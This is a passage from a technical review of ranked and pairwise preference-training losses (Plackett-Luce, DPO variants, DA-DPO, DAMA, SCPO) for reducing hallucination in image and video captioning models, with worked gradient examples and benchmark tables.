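Plackett-Luce makes an assumption about how judges disagree. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, points out that its formula is identical to one in the Cox model, which statisticians use to study survival times. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two individuals' risks stays constant over time. The equivalent assumption for rankings rules out cases such as comparing a caption that half the judges love and half hate with one that everybody finds acceptable. A long, rich description with one bad error might split judges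 this way. Plackett-Luce gives each response only one score, so it would probably represent such preferences poorly. Bradley-Terry and ordinary DPO have the same limitation, so it is not a reason to prefer pairs to rankings.

The four losses can take about the same amount of compute, because each uses the log-probability of every caption once under the trained model and once under the reference model. The all-pairs loss takes much more only if the software treats the six pairs as separate training examples. It then processes each caption three times, for 12 caption evaluations per model instead of four.

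### The first update

Each loss gives a caption a push, which is the direction and strength with which gradient descent moves the caption's log-probability. In a DPO pair, the push is β times the gradient weight, upwards for the winner and downwards for the loser. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, so each pair initially contributes +0.5β to its winner and −0.5β to its loser.

In the all-pairs loss, caption S wins all three comparisons, so its total push is +1.5. Caption A wins two and loses one, so its total is +0.5. If the loss uses only adjacent pairs, A loses to S and beats B, and the two pushes cancel.

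For Plackett-Luce, each stage raises the caption that the judge should pick by 1 − p and lowers every other remaining caption by its own p, where p is the probability of picking that caption. At the start, p is 1/4 at the first stage, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. The pushes are therefore

$$S: 1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34 \qquad A: -\tfrac14+\big(1-\tfrac13\big)=\tfrac{5}{12}$$

$$B: -\tfrac14-\tfrac13+\big(1-\tfrac12\big)=-\tfrac1{12} \qquad C: -\tfrac14-\tfrac13-\tfrac12=-\tfrac{13}{12}$$

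This table compares the losses at the first update, with the usual single pair for reference.

| Loss | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair, S over C | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Adjacent pairs | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All pairs | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Best against the rest | +3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Plackett-Luce | +3/4 | +5/12 | −1/12 | −13/12 |

On the first update, the adjacent pairs have exactly the same effect as the single pair S over C, so making and ranking A and B adds nothing. This weakens the case that small gaps teach finer distinctions, although the equivalence does not hold for later updates.

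The all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses both raise caption A, even though it puts the bicycles in the wrong place. The best-against-the-rest loss lowers it as much as it lowers the caption with the dog. Lowering A wastes information if A is a useful step towards accurate captions, but raising it seems counterproductive if the aim is to stop the model from producing any hallucination.

Plackett-Luce also pushes C down harder than it pushes S up, because C is passed over at all three stages. If the judge instead repeatedly picked the worst remaining caption, the asymmetry would reverse and S would get the strongest push. The all-pairs loss treats both ends of the ranking alike.

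The pattern of the pushes matters more than their overall size. The all-pairs pushes are larger partly because the loss sums six terms. AMP and the caption-chain study both use the AdamW optimiser, which largely corrects for the scale of a loss.

Ranking mistakes also affect the losses differently. If the data have A and B in the wrong order, best against the rest is unaffected, but the all-pairs and Plackett-Luce losses raise B and lower A. Gupta and colleagues make a related objection to Plackett-Luce, that it needs reliable full rankings, which are expensive to obtain. If S and A are swapped instead, best against the rest lowers the correct caption, S, by 1/4, while the all-pairs loss still raises it by 0.5 and Plackett-Luce by 5/12.

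These figures assume that training can adjust each caption independently, but the captions share words and model parameters. S and A are identical up to the last word, so every earlier word has the same gradient in both captions, and these gradients cancel in the comparison S over A. This leaves only a push towards "back" and away from "roof". The push on "white" is the sum of the pushes on S and A, the two captions that contain it, which is +2 for all pairs, +7/6 for Plackett-Luce and +0.5 for the other losses.

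### How the middle captions separate

The adjacent pairs start to differ from the single pair as soon as the rewards are unequal. Suppose early training has raised the implicit reward of S to 1 and lowered that of C to −1, while A and B are still at 0. The pairs S over A and B over C now each have a margin of 1, so their weights have dropped from 0.5 to 0.27. A over B still has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Caption A therefore gets −0.27 from losing to S and +0.5 from beating B, a net push of +0.23.

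| Loss | S (reward 1) | A (reward 0) | B (reward 0) | C (reward −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair, S over C | +0.12 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Adjacent pairs | +0.27 | +0.23 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| All pairs | +0.66 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.66 |
| Best against the rest | +0.47 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Plackett-Luce | +0.47 | +0.38 | −0.35 | −0.50 |

With adjacent pairs, the middle captions now move apart almost as fast as the outer ones. With the single pair, the model has nearly stopped learning and still learns nothing about A and B. So adjacent comparisons teach the model about the middle of the ranking, but only once the ends have begun to separate.

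Best against the rest, by contrast, now lowers A and B almost three times as strongly as C, because it concentrates on the wrong captions with the highest rewards. This helps to tell the correct caption from a near miss. But it lowers A and B equally when their rewards are equal, so the loss itself never separates them.

The all-pairs loss gradually turns into the adjacent loss. If the four rewards reach 3, 1, −1 and −3, each adjacent pair has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for S over B and A over C, and almost zero for S over C. The non-adjacent pairs' share of the total weight falls from half at the start to about a tenth. These pairs therefore have a direct effect mostly in early training, or on prompts where the model still gets the order wrong.

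All of these losses order the captions by implicit reward, but their probabilities may follow a different order. If the reference model assigns A about 20 times the probability of S, their log-probabilities differ by about 3. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of S must then exceed that of A by more than about 0.3 for S to be the more probable caption. A model can therefore rank every caption correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to write that the bicycles are on the roof.

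### What the caption chains show

Blume and colleagues tested three of these approaches on their video caption chains, using two small open models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Plackett-Luce training used the whole ranking. Best-against-the-rest training used the same captions but ignored the order of the wrong ones. DPO training used only the top two captions in each chain, the equivalent of S over A. Training lasted 1,000 steps with eight chains per step, about one pass through the 8,000 training chains. All three methods used β = 0.3 and included a small next-token loss. The researchers also trained a fourth set of models by ordinary fine-tuning on the correct captions.

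Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared each caption of an unseen video with a reference caption and graded it from 1 to 10. These are the results for PE-Video, one of the two video collections.

| Training | PerceptionLM: relevance | PerceptionLM: order of events | Qwen2.5-VL: relevance | Qwen2.5-VL: order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.72 | 5.82 | 6.74 | 6.63 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.35 | 6.07 | 7.31 | 7.64 |
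| DPO, top two captions | 7.57 | 7.78 | 7.33 | 7.60 |
| Best against the rest | 7.57 | 7.80 | 7.35 | 7.66 |
| Plackett-Luce | 7.67 | 7.93 | 7.46 | 7.75 |

Plackett-Luce scored highest or tied for highest on all four measures, with both models and on both video collections, though its gains over DPO were modest. For PerceptionLM, DPO raised relevance by 0.85 compared with no training, and Plackett-Luce scored 0.10 higher than DPO. For Qwen2.5-VL, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on good captions. DPO added almost nothing to that, and Plackett-Luce added 0.15. The advantage of Plackett-Luce over DPO nearly disappeared when the part of Qwen2.5-VL that processes the video was frozen.

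Claude had also made the training chains, so it might favour captions that resemble its own. Blume and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-OSS-20B, which gave much lower scores but a similar order. PerceptionLM's relevance score on PE-Video was 5.03 with DPO, 5.06 with best against the rest and 5.14 with Plackett-Luce. The two judges' scores for individual captions had a rank correlation of 0.72 for relevance but only 0.45 for fluency.

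People saw less of a difference between the methods. They compared captions from the PerceptionLM models on 100 videos for each pair of methods, and preferred Plackett-Luce to best-against-the-rest 53% of the time and to DPO 56% of the time. With 100 videos, the standard error is five percentage points, so neither result is clearly distinguishable from an even split. A 56% preference would need about 270 videos to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

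The human comparisons also help separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. When the rival models were trained on captions with single injected errors instead of chains, people preferred the Plackett-Luce model 60% and 61% of the time. The change of data raised its preference rate over best against the rest from 53% to 60%. The samples are small, so how much each contributes is uncertain, but the chains seem to matter at least as much as the loss.

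ARGUS, a video captioning benchmark, measures hallucination more directly. A language model checks whether a reference caption supports each sentence of the generated caption, and the results give a hallucination cost. An omission cost measures what the generated caption leaves out. Both costs penalise describing events in the wrong order, and lower is better.

| Training | PerceptionLM: hallucination | PerceptionLM: omission | Qwen2.5-VL: hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL: omission |
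|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.679 | 0.895 | 0.664 | 0.820 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.712 | 0.875 | 0.703 | 0.786 |
| DPO, top two captions | 0.570 | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.786 |
| Best against the rest | 0.572 | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.772 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.562 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.772 |

DPO achieves most of the reduction in PerceptionLM's hallucination, and Plackett-Luce reduces it by less than a further 0.01. Every form of training made Qwen2.5-VL hallucinate slightly more. Blume and colleagues explain that the untrained model writes short captions, which contain few hallucinations but omit a lot. Among the trained versions, the choice of loss makes almost no difference to hallucination.

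VDC, another captioning benchmark, tests whether a language model can answer questions about a video from the generated caption alone. PerceptionLM's accuracy was 43.6% with DPO and 44.5% with Plackett-Luce. Qwen2.5-VL scored 45.4% with DPO, 45.5% with best against the rest, and 45.3% with Plackett-Luce, the same as with fine-tuning. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions with paragraph-length answers, PerceptionLM scored 64.4% with either DPO or Plackett-Luce. Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.2% with Plackett-Luce and 82.6% with DPO, a difference of less than one standard error.

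### Does the exact ranking loss matter?

Plackett-Luce keeps pushing responses apart even after they are in the right order. Blume and colleagues therefore tried a hinge loss, which does nothing once the order is right. Write s for the log-probability of a caption. The loss averages the following over all pairs in which caption i ranks above caption j:

$$\max(0,\; s_j - s_i)$$

A pair that ranks S over A contributes to the loss only when the model gives A the higher probability. The loss then raises the log-probability of S and lowers that of A with constant strength until the order changes. Unlike the other losses, this one compares log-probabilities directly, so it needs no reference model.

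On PE-Video, PerceptionLM scored 7.58 on relevance with the hinge loss and 7.67 with Plackett-Luce, and 7.72 on descriptiveness with either. For Qwen2.5-VL, Plackett-Luce did better on relevance (7.46 against 7.34), but the hinge loss did slightly better on the order of events (7.79 against 7.75). For PerceptionLM, the hinge loss did at least as well as DPO on every measure, and clearly better on descriptiveness (7.72 against 7.59). Some of the benefit of ranking therefore seems to come from using the whole chain, whatever the exact formula.

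A smaller experiment with chains made by GPT-OSS-20B included RankNet, which is essentially the all-pairs DPO loss without the reference model. It scored 4.91 for relevance, between the hinge loss at 4.86 and Plackett-Luce at 5.27. Blume and colleagues conclude that the reference model helps. That is plausible, but RankNet also differs from Plackett-Luce by splitting the ranking into pairs. Finding out which difference matters would require testing the all-pairs loss with a reference model, which is AMP's core loss but was not included in the experiment.

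A more important gap for anyone deciding whether to collect graded data is that the caption-chain study doesn't test DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses, which Gupta and colleagues describe as the standard implementation. Its DPO models compare the best caption with the second best. The results therefore show that a full chain is somewhat better than this narrow comparison, but not that it is better than the usual comparison of best and worst. It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from the order or simply from more text, since at each step the ranking methods process every caption in a chain and DPO processes two.

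The best-against-the-rest baseline may also be a weak version of its method. In Gupta and colleagues' own tests on text, a model based on Mistral-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.2% with one accepted response against the rest, 16.6% with DPO and 18.4% with several accepted responses. For Llama-3-8B, the corresponding rates were 17.3%, 16.9% and 18.4%.

### Ranked and pairwise training on text

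Work on text offers a cleaner comparison. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained language models on rankings of five responses, using either pairwise DPO or Plackett-Luce for the same number of steps. They argue that splitting a ranking into pairs wastes information because it treats the comparisons as independent. For four responses, six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of them are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

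They then checked how well each model's length-adjusted probabilities reproduced the correct order of a fixed set of responses. Plackett-Luce did slightly better than DPO in all three models. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after DPO and 0.113 after Plackett-Luce. For the second model, it was 0.042 after DPO and 0.047 after Plackett-Luce, a difference about as large as the standard error. For the third, it was 0.448 after DPO and 0.453 after Plackett-Luce.

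Ranking other models' responses correctly is also a different skill from writing good ones. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 text instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Plackett-Luce won 68.9% of its comparisons with the same model without that training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained the same way won only 48.6%.

Haldar and colleagues propose a family of losses called f-RPO (ranked f-divergence preference optimisation) as an improvement. An f-divergence, such as KL divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. f-RPO builds one distribution that favours highly ranked responses and another that favours low-ranked ones, and trains the model to tell them apart.

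In practice this means assigning two weights to each response. Their method picks a rank with probability proportional to the number of ranks below it, and then picks a lower rank with probability proportional to the distance between the two. The loss raises the first response and lowers the second. For the four captions, the chances a of being the raised one are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, from S to C. The chances b of being the lowered one are 0, 1/12, 5/18 and 23/36. The version based on reverse KL divergence is then

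$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RKL}} = \sum_i \big[a_i\, e^{-u(y_i)} + b_i\, u(y_i)\big]$$

The push on each caption is a·e^(−u) − b, again in units of β. At the start of training, the pushes are +0.50, +0.25, −0.11 and −0.64, much like those of Plackett-Luce. The two losses differ later in training because here each push depends only on the caption's own reward. Caption A stops rising when its reward reaches log 4, or about 1.39, and caption B settles at about −0.51. Caption C keeps getting the same downward push however unlikely it becomes. A version based on total variation, another f-divergence, avoids this because its pushes fade for responses with very high or very low rewards.

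For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the reverse KL version raised the rank correlation to 0.165, a larger gain than switching from DPO to Plackett-Luce gave. The total variation version beat the untrained models in 55.3% to 94.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, depending on the model. If these results also hold for images, the form of the ranking loss could matter more than whether training uses pairs or rankings.

Haldar and colleagues also prove that, at the optimum, the implicit rewards follow the true order of quality. The proof assumes that the responses to a prompt are independent samples from one distribution and that no two are equally good. Their data fit the first assumption only loosely, since five different models wrote the responses. They kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighbouring scores, which removes the close comparisons that AMP relies on.

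### When two responses share a level

Real graded data often contain ties. For example, a fifth caption, A′, might read "A white motorhome is on a street with three bicycles on its back." It has one error, just like A, and there is no obvious reason to rank either above the other. A pairwise loss can leave out the comparison between them, as Li and colleagues did with tied scores in the data for Silkie. Plackett-Luce can't leave it out, because its formula depends on which caption the judge picks next.

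The exact solution is to add up the probabilities of all the orders that are consistent with the levels. Two tied responses have two possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, use an approximation designed for recommender systems, where a user may give the same rating to many films. Suppose a level contains a set T of k tied responses, and let R be the set of those responses and all lower ones. The loss for that level, apart from a constant, is

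$$-\sum_{y\in T} u(y) + k\log\sum_{y\in R} e^{u(y)}$$

The full loss adds this up over every level except the lowest. In effect, the approximation leaves each response in the pool after the judge has picked it. Take A and A′ as the tied pair above B and C, with all rewards equal. The exact probability that A and A′ take the first two places is 1/6, and the approximation, with its constant restored, gives 1/8. Zhu and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the exact probability, so the approximate loss is always at least as high as the exact one. The gap between the two losses is at most

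$$(k-1)\log\Big(1+\frac{\text{total } e^{u} \text{ of the tied responses}}{\text{total } e^{u} \text{ of the lower responses}}\Big)$$

This limit grows as the model learns to favour the tied responses, and shrinks when lower-ranked responses are hard to tell apart from them. Survival analysis has long used the same formula, known as Breslow's approximation, for deaths recorded at the same time.

The approximation also changes how the loss treats ties. The exact loss treats the order of A and A′ as unknown and allows either. The approximate loss pushes A down once A accounts for more than half of the total in the pool, so it pulls the two captions towards equal rewards. This makes sense if the captions are equally good, but less so if they are merely hard to compare, as with the bowl of fruit and the pitcher of water on the empty table.

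Zhu and colleagues compared training on four levels of preference with training on two, preferred films and the rest, using the MovieLens collection of film ratings. Their measure gives more credit when a user's preferred films appear near the top of the list. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score for the top five films was 0.0650 with two levels and 0.0732 with four, a gain of about 12%. The two-level version scored higher in every comparison than a loss that sums over all pairs of preferred and other items, although on MovieLens the lead was sometimes smaller than the standard error.

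## Adjacent levels: what small quality gaps teach

AMP's first hypothesis is that neighbouring levels make better training pairs than distant ones. Research on text models is split on this. According to *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), some methods try to make the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses as large as possible, while others look for minimal differences.

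The argument for small gaps is that a wide pair such as S over C loses most of its weight once the model has learned an easy difference, such as the dog or the length.

On the other hand, judges make more mistakes on close pairs, and those mistakes don't fade. As the model learns the right order, the margin of a mislabelled pair becomes negative and its weight grows. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong and nothing marks out which ones. Training then settles at the margin m where right and wrong labels pull equally hard:

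$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) = e\,\sigma(m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The margin settles at about 2.9 when 5% of the labels are wrong, and at 0.85 when 30% are wrong. Close pairs may therefore keep their weight for longer, yet the model may learn less from them.

### AMP's single-pair runs

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on one pair of levels at a time. The automatic check can reorder the responses, so the table lists only the usual source of the responses at each level.

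| Training pair | Usual writers | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | MRHal-Bench hallucination rate (cumulative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| S over B | Reference, 7B | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| S over A | Reference, 13B | 2.61 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| A over C | 13B, 2B | 2.33 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| B over C | 7B, 2B | 2.45 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Zhang and colleagues narrow the quality gap twice, from S over B to S over A and from A over C to B over C, and report that both changes improve performance. The changes raise the MMHal-Bench score by 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. The first barely changes the hallucination rate, since 0.50 and 0.51 differ by a single question. The second lowers it by six percentage points, or about six of the 96 questions, which is not much more than the standard error of either rate.

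A fifth run, from the experiment on the number of levels, paired the reference answer with the 34B model's response and scored 2.69, with a hallucination rate of 0.47. The score rises from 2.50 to 2.61 to 2.69 as the model producing the rejected response gets larger. This is probably the best support in AMP's data for the hypothesis. However, Zhang and colleagues tried several combinations of models for each number of levels and reported only the best, so the 2.69 may be partly luck.

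In the same runs, raising the quality of the chosen response also improved scores. Among pairs one level apart, S over A scores 0.16 higher than B over C. Among pairs two levels apart, S over B scores 0.17 higher than A over C. Improving the chosen response helped slightly more than narrowing the gap, even though the experiment was meant to show the value of narrow gaps. This comparison is rough because the levels are not evenly spaced.

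A more serious problem is that changing the pair also changes where the responses come from. The level B response usually comes from the model being trained. The first narrowing removes that response from the rejected position, and the second puts it in the chosen position. Training may work better when it makes the model's own errors less likely, and when the chosen response is one the model might write. If so, the first narrowing loses an advantage and the second gains one, which would explain why only the second reduced hallucination, even if the size of the gap had no effect. A cleaner test would take all four levels from one model, for example by sampling many captions and grading them.

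None of these four runs is a good recipe by itself, because they all lowered the model's LLaVA-Bench scores for detailed descriptions and complex questions. Training on B over C lowered the score for complex questions from 89.2 to 81.6.

### Learning from two weak answers

Training on B over C raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.01 to 2.45 and lowered the hallucination rate from 61% to 51%. This improvement is surprising because the chosen response is roughly what the model would have written anyway, and the rejected one is usually worse.

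In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on work with text. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the delta), even if neither is better than what it already produces. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response before this training. Ordinary fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred responses with three headings to responses with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed.

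The responses differed by only one heading, but training exaggerated that difference far beyond anything in the data. A small quality gap therefore doesn't stop the model from learning a shallow feature if that feature separates the responses every time. For example, if level B captions were consistently a little shorter than level C captions, DPO could teach the model to be very brief.

A second experiment is similar to preferring B over C. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. So it matters which response is preferred, though the gain is small.

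They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Two teachers label the same inputs, and training makes the better teacher's label more probable and the worse teacher's label less probable. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Where they disagree, the better teacher is right more often, so the remaining push points in a useful direction on average. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosine similarities of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher to the perfect classifier. In high dimensions, a suitable amount of training improves the student with high probability if

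$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

Here s measures how closely the difference between the teachers aligns with the student's existing errors. If the student is right about 70% of the time (α₀ = 0.6) and the teachers are right about 67% and 60% of the time (0.5 and 0.3), the first term is 0.128, so the condition holds as long as s is below about 0.21. In high dimensions s is usually close to zero, because unrelated errors rarely align.

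Because of this cancellation, training on B over C does little to correct errors that both responses share. If the 7B and 2B models both put the bicycles on the roof, for example, correcting that error requires a response without it, which level S provides.

However, delta learning doesn't explain why B over C beat A over C. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, always choosing the larger model's response, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance after training increased with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The smallest gaps were generally the least useful, and preferring the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model even made the trained 8B model worse. In those cases, the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially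 harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own.

Noisy labels may account for some of this. In the study's best dataset, which labelled a 3B model's responses as better than a 1.5B model's, GPT-4o also chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of cases. Training on that dataset raised an 8B model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from a dataset that used much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge. A rough ranking by model size can therefore work, but the gap in this case was fairly wide.

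### DA-DPO: different weights for easy and hard pairs

Difficulty-aware DPO keeps the existing pairs but changes how much each one influences training. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) first measured how training differs between easy and hard pairs. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 90% of BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs whose rejected responses come from weakening the image or inserting errors, and divided the remaining 10% into quarters by estimated difficulty. Throughout training, implicit rewards stayed lower for the hardest quarter than for the easiest.

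Qiu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to easy pairs, but wrong labels would produce a similar pattern because they limit how far apart the rewards can usefully get. A low margin on hard pairs could be appropriate if their labels are unreliable.

To estimate difficulty, DA-DPO uses two existing models and no extra training. CLIP measures how much better the chosen response matches the image, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B measures how much more probable it is:

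$$g_{\text{CLIP}} = \cos(\text{image}, y_w) - \cos(\text{image}, y_l)$$

$$g_{\text{LLaVA}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

A large gap means an easy pair. The method standardises each gap across the dataset and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly its percentile. Call these numbers p_CLIP and p_LLaVA. They combine into a multiplier:

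$$\hat\beta = 1 + 0.53\,p_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.47\,p_{\text{LLaVA}}$$

The two weights depend on how often CLIP and LLaVA each score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The models complement each other. In a test, a larger version of CLIP got 89% of caption pairs right but only 59% of question-answering pairs, while LLaVA got 51% and 85%.

The loss is ordinary DPO with the margin multiplied by β̂:

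$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,[u(y_w)-u(y_l)]\big)$$

If S over C is at the 95th percentile on both measures and S over A is at the 20th, their multipliers are 1.95 and 1.2. The larger multiplier makes DA-DPO learn easy pairs faster at first, but their push also decreases sooner. Qiu and colleagues' description of the method as giving easy pairs less weight is therefore true only later in training. At a margin m, the push is proportional to β̂σ(−β̂m). When m is 0, an easy pair with β̂ = 2 gets twice the push of a hard pair with β̂ = 1. The pushes are equal at a margin of 0.88, and at a margin of 2 the easy pair's push is 0.04 and the hard pair's is 0.12.

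The difficulty estimate also has weaknesses. LLaVA's log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so a long rejected response tends to make a pair look easy. More worryingly, if the "rejected" response is actually better, both gaps may be negative. The pair then looks very hard, so the method keeps it when it should ignore it.

The table shows the results for three models trained on BPO. SEED-Bench is a general test of image understanding.

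| Model and training | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench CHAIR_S | SEED-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, none | 36.4% | 51.0% | 54.7% | 66.1% |
| DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 43.3% | 57.8% |
| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 39.7% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, none | 33.9% | 52.4% | 56.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 45.7% | 61.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |
| DA-DPO | 32.2% | 59.0% | 37.0% | 61.4% |
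| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, none | 70.4% | 74.8% | 41.3% | 75.8% |
| DPO | 59.0% | 66.5% | 34.3% | 73.7% |
| DA-DPO | 51.8% | 64.1% | 28.0% | 75.6% |

Models trained with DA-DPO hallucinate less than those trained with DPO in every case, and DA-DPO avoids most of the damage to general ability. It also beat DPO on AMBER when Qiu and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback (29.7% against 34.5%) or 10,000 human comparisons (27.6% against 33.7%).

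Some of DA-DPO's improvement over plain DPO comes from a larger β. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, plain DPO used β = 0.1, whereas DA-DPO used β = 0.2 and then multiplied it by about 1.5 on average, giving a typical β of around 0.3. Plain DPO with β = 0.3 had an AMBER hallucination rate of 29.4%, so the larger β accounts for most of the drop from 35.7% with the original DPO setting to 28.0% with DA-DPO. It doesn't account for the other gains, because plain DPO with β = 0.3 still had a CHAIR_S of 45.3% and a SEED-Bench accuracy of 54.7%.

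Qiu and colleagues also tested the effect of gap size directly by training LLaVA-v1.5-7B with plain DPO on one quarter of the range of gaps at a time.

| Gap between responses | CLIP estimate: AMBER Hal | CLIP estimate: CHAIR_S | LLaVA estimate: AMBER Hal | LLaVA estimate: CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 37.6% | 41.3% | 35.4% | 46.7% |
| Second quarter | 37.5% | 43.0% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
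| Third quarter | 37.9% | 51.0% | 30.5% | 48.3% |
| Largest quarter | 38.9% | 52.7% | 32.4% | 46.3% |

When CLIP estimates the quality gap, small gaps give clearly better results on Object HalBench and make almost no difference on AMBER. When LLaVA estimates it, the smallest gaps give the worst result on AMBER, and the second-smallest quarter of gaps gives the best result on Object HalBench. Qiu and colleagues attribute the poor results for the smallest gaps to noisy pairs, including some whose rejected response is correct. Moderately small gaps may be the best compromise, but that depends heavily on how one measures the gap.

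Deleting easy pairs is less effective than reweighting them, so even easy pairs evidently contain something useful to learn. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs changed DPO's CHAIR_S from 43.3% to 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7%, respectively.

### DAMA and SCPO

DAMA, by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DAMA*, also uses a larger β for easier pairs. A language model splits each response into short sentences, and CLIP compares each one with the image. A softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to one. The difference δ between the chosen and rejected responses' total shares then sets β for the pair:

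$$\beta_{\text{pair}} = \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)}$$

where δ̄ is the average difference across the dataset. This measure has its own length problem. If every sentence matched the image equally well, a chosen response with six sentences and a rejected one with four would have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the pair would count as easier just because the chosen response is longer.

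The other half of DAMA adjusts β to the model's progress. It removes outliers from the current batch and compares the average reward margin with a running average from earlier batches. If the current margin is larger, it raises β for the whole batch.

Lu and colleagues tested both parts on LLaVA-v1.5-7B with 22,000 existing preference pairs. On Object HalBench, 21.7% of responses contained a hallucination after plain DPO. The pair-by-pair adjustment reduced this to 17.5%, the batch adjustment to 12.0%, and the two together to 9.1%. On MMHal-Bench, the full method reduced the hallucination rate from 57% with DPO to 41%. Most of the improvement on Object HalBench comes from the batch adjustment, which treats every pair in a batch alike, so it is weaker evidence for emphasising close pairs than its size suggests.

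Semantic curriculum preference optimisation (SCPO) changes the order of the pairs instead. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) train on 5,000 easy examples, then 9,000 medium ones, then 7,000 hard ones. They score difficulty by adding the model's uncertainty, the semantic similarity of the two alternatives and the fine-grained visual differences between their images. The loss compares images as well as responses. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model, which resets every implicit reward to 0.

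| Stage completed | LLaVA-v1.5-7B: CHAIR_S | LLaVA-v1.5-7B: MMHal-Bench rate | LLaVA-v1.6-7B: CHAIR_S | LLaVA-v1.6-7B: MMHal-Bench rate | LLaVA-v1.5-13B: CHAIR_S | LLaVA-v1.5-13B: MMHal-Bench rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 59% | 12.0% | 43% | 49.3% | 55% |
| Easy | 27.7% | 54% | 8.3% | 46% | 28.3% | 49% |
| Medium | 25.3% | 48% | 8.6% | 38% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Hard | 20.3% | 44% | 7.0% | 32% | 23.3% | 46% |

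The easy stage produces most of the reduction in object hallucination. Harder examples usually help further, but for the 13B model the last stage raises the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 39% to 46%. Later stages also add more training, so the table can't show that difficulty itself is responsible for these changes.

Reversing the training order gives a better comparison. LLaVA-v1.6-7B had a CHAIR_S of 10.0% after training on only the hard examples, compared with 8.3% after only the easy ones, even though there were more hard examples. Its MMHal-Bench rate was 46% in both cases. When the model trained on hard examples went through the medium and easy stages, its CHAIR_S rose to 12.3%, no better than before training. The poor result from starting with hard examples suggests that they are not inherently more useful for training.

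Sorting by itself has little effect. Without sorting or updates to the reference model, CHAIR_S was 9.0% and the MMHal-Bench rate was 42%. With sorting alone they were 9.7% and 38%; with updating alone, 9.0% and 40%; and with both, 7.0% and 32%. Li, Yan and colleagues conclude that the two changes reinforce each other. That is plausible, although two percentage points of CHAIR_S is only six of the benchmark's 300 descriptions.

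### Gap size or the quality of the chosen response?

The most careful experiments on this question use text. Pan, Cai and colleagues (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025) ranked five responses to each prompt with a separate reward model, then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
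|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
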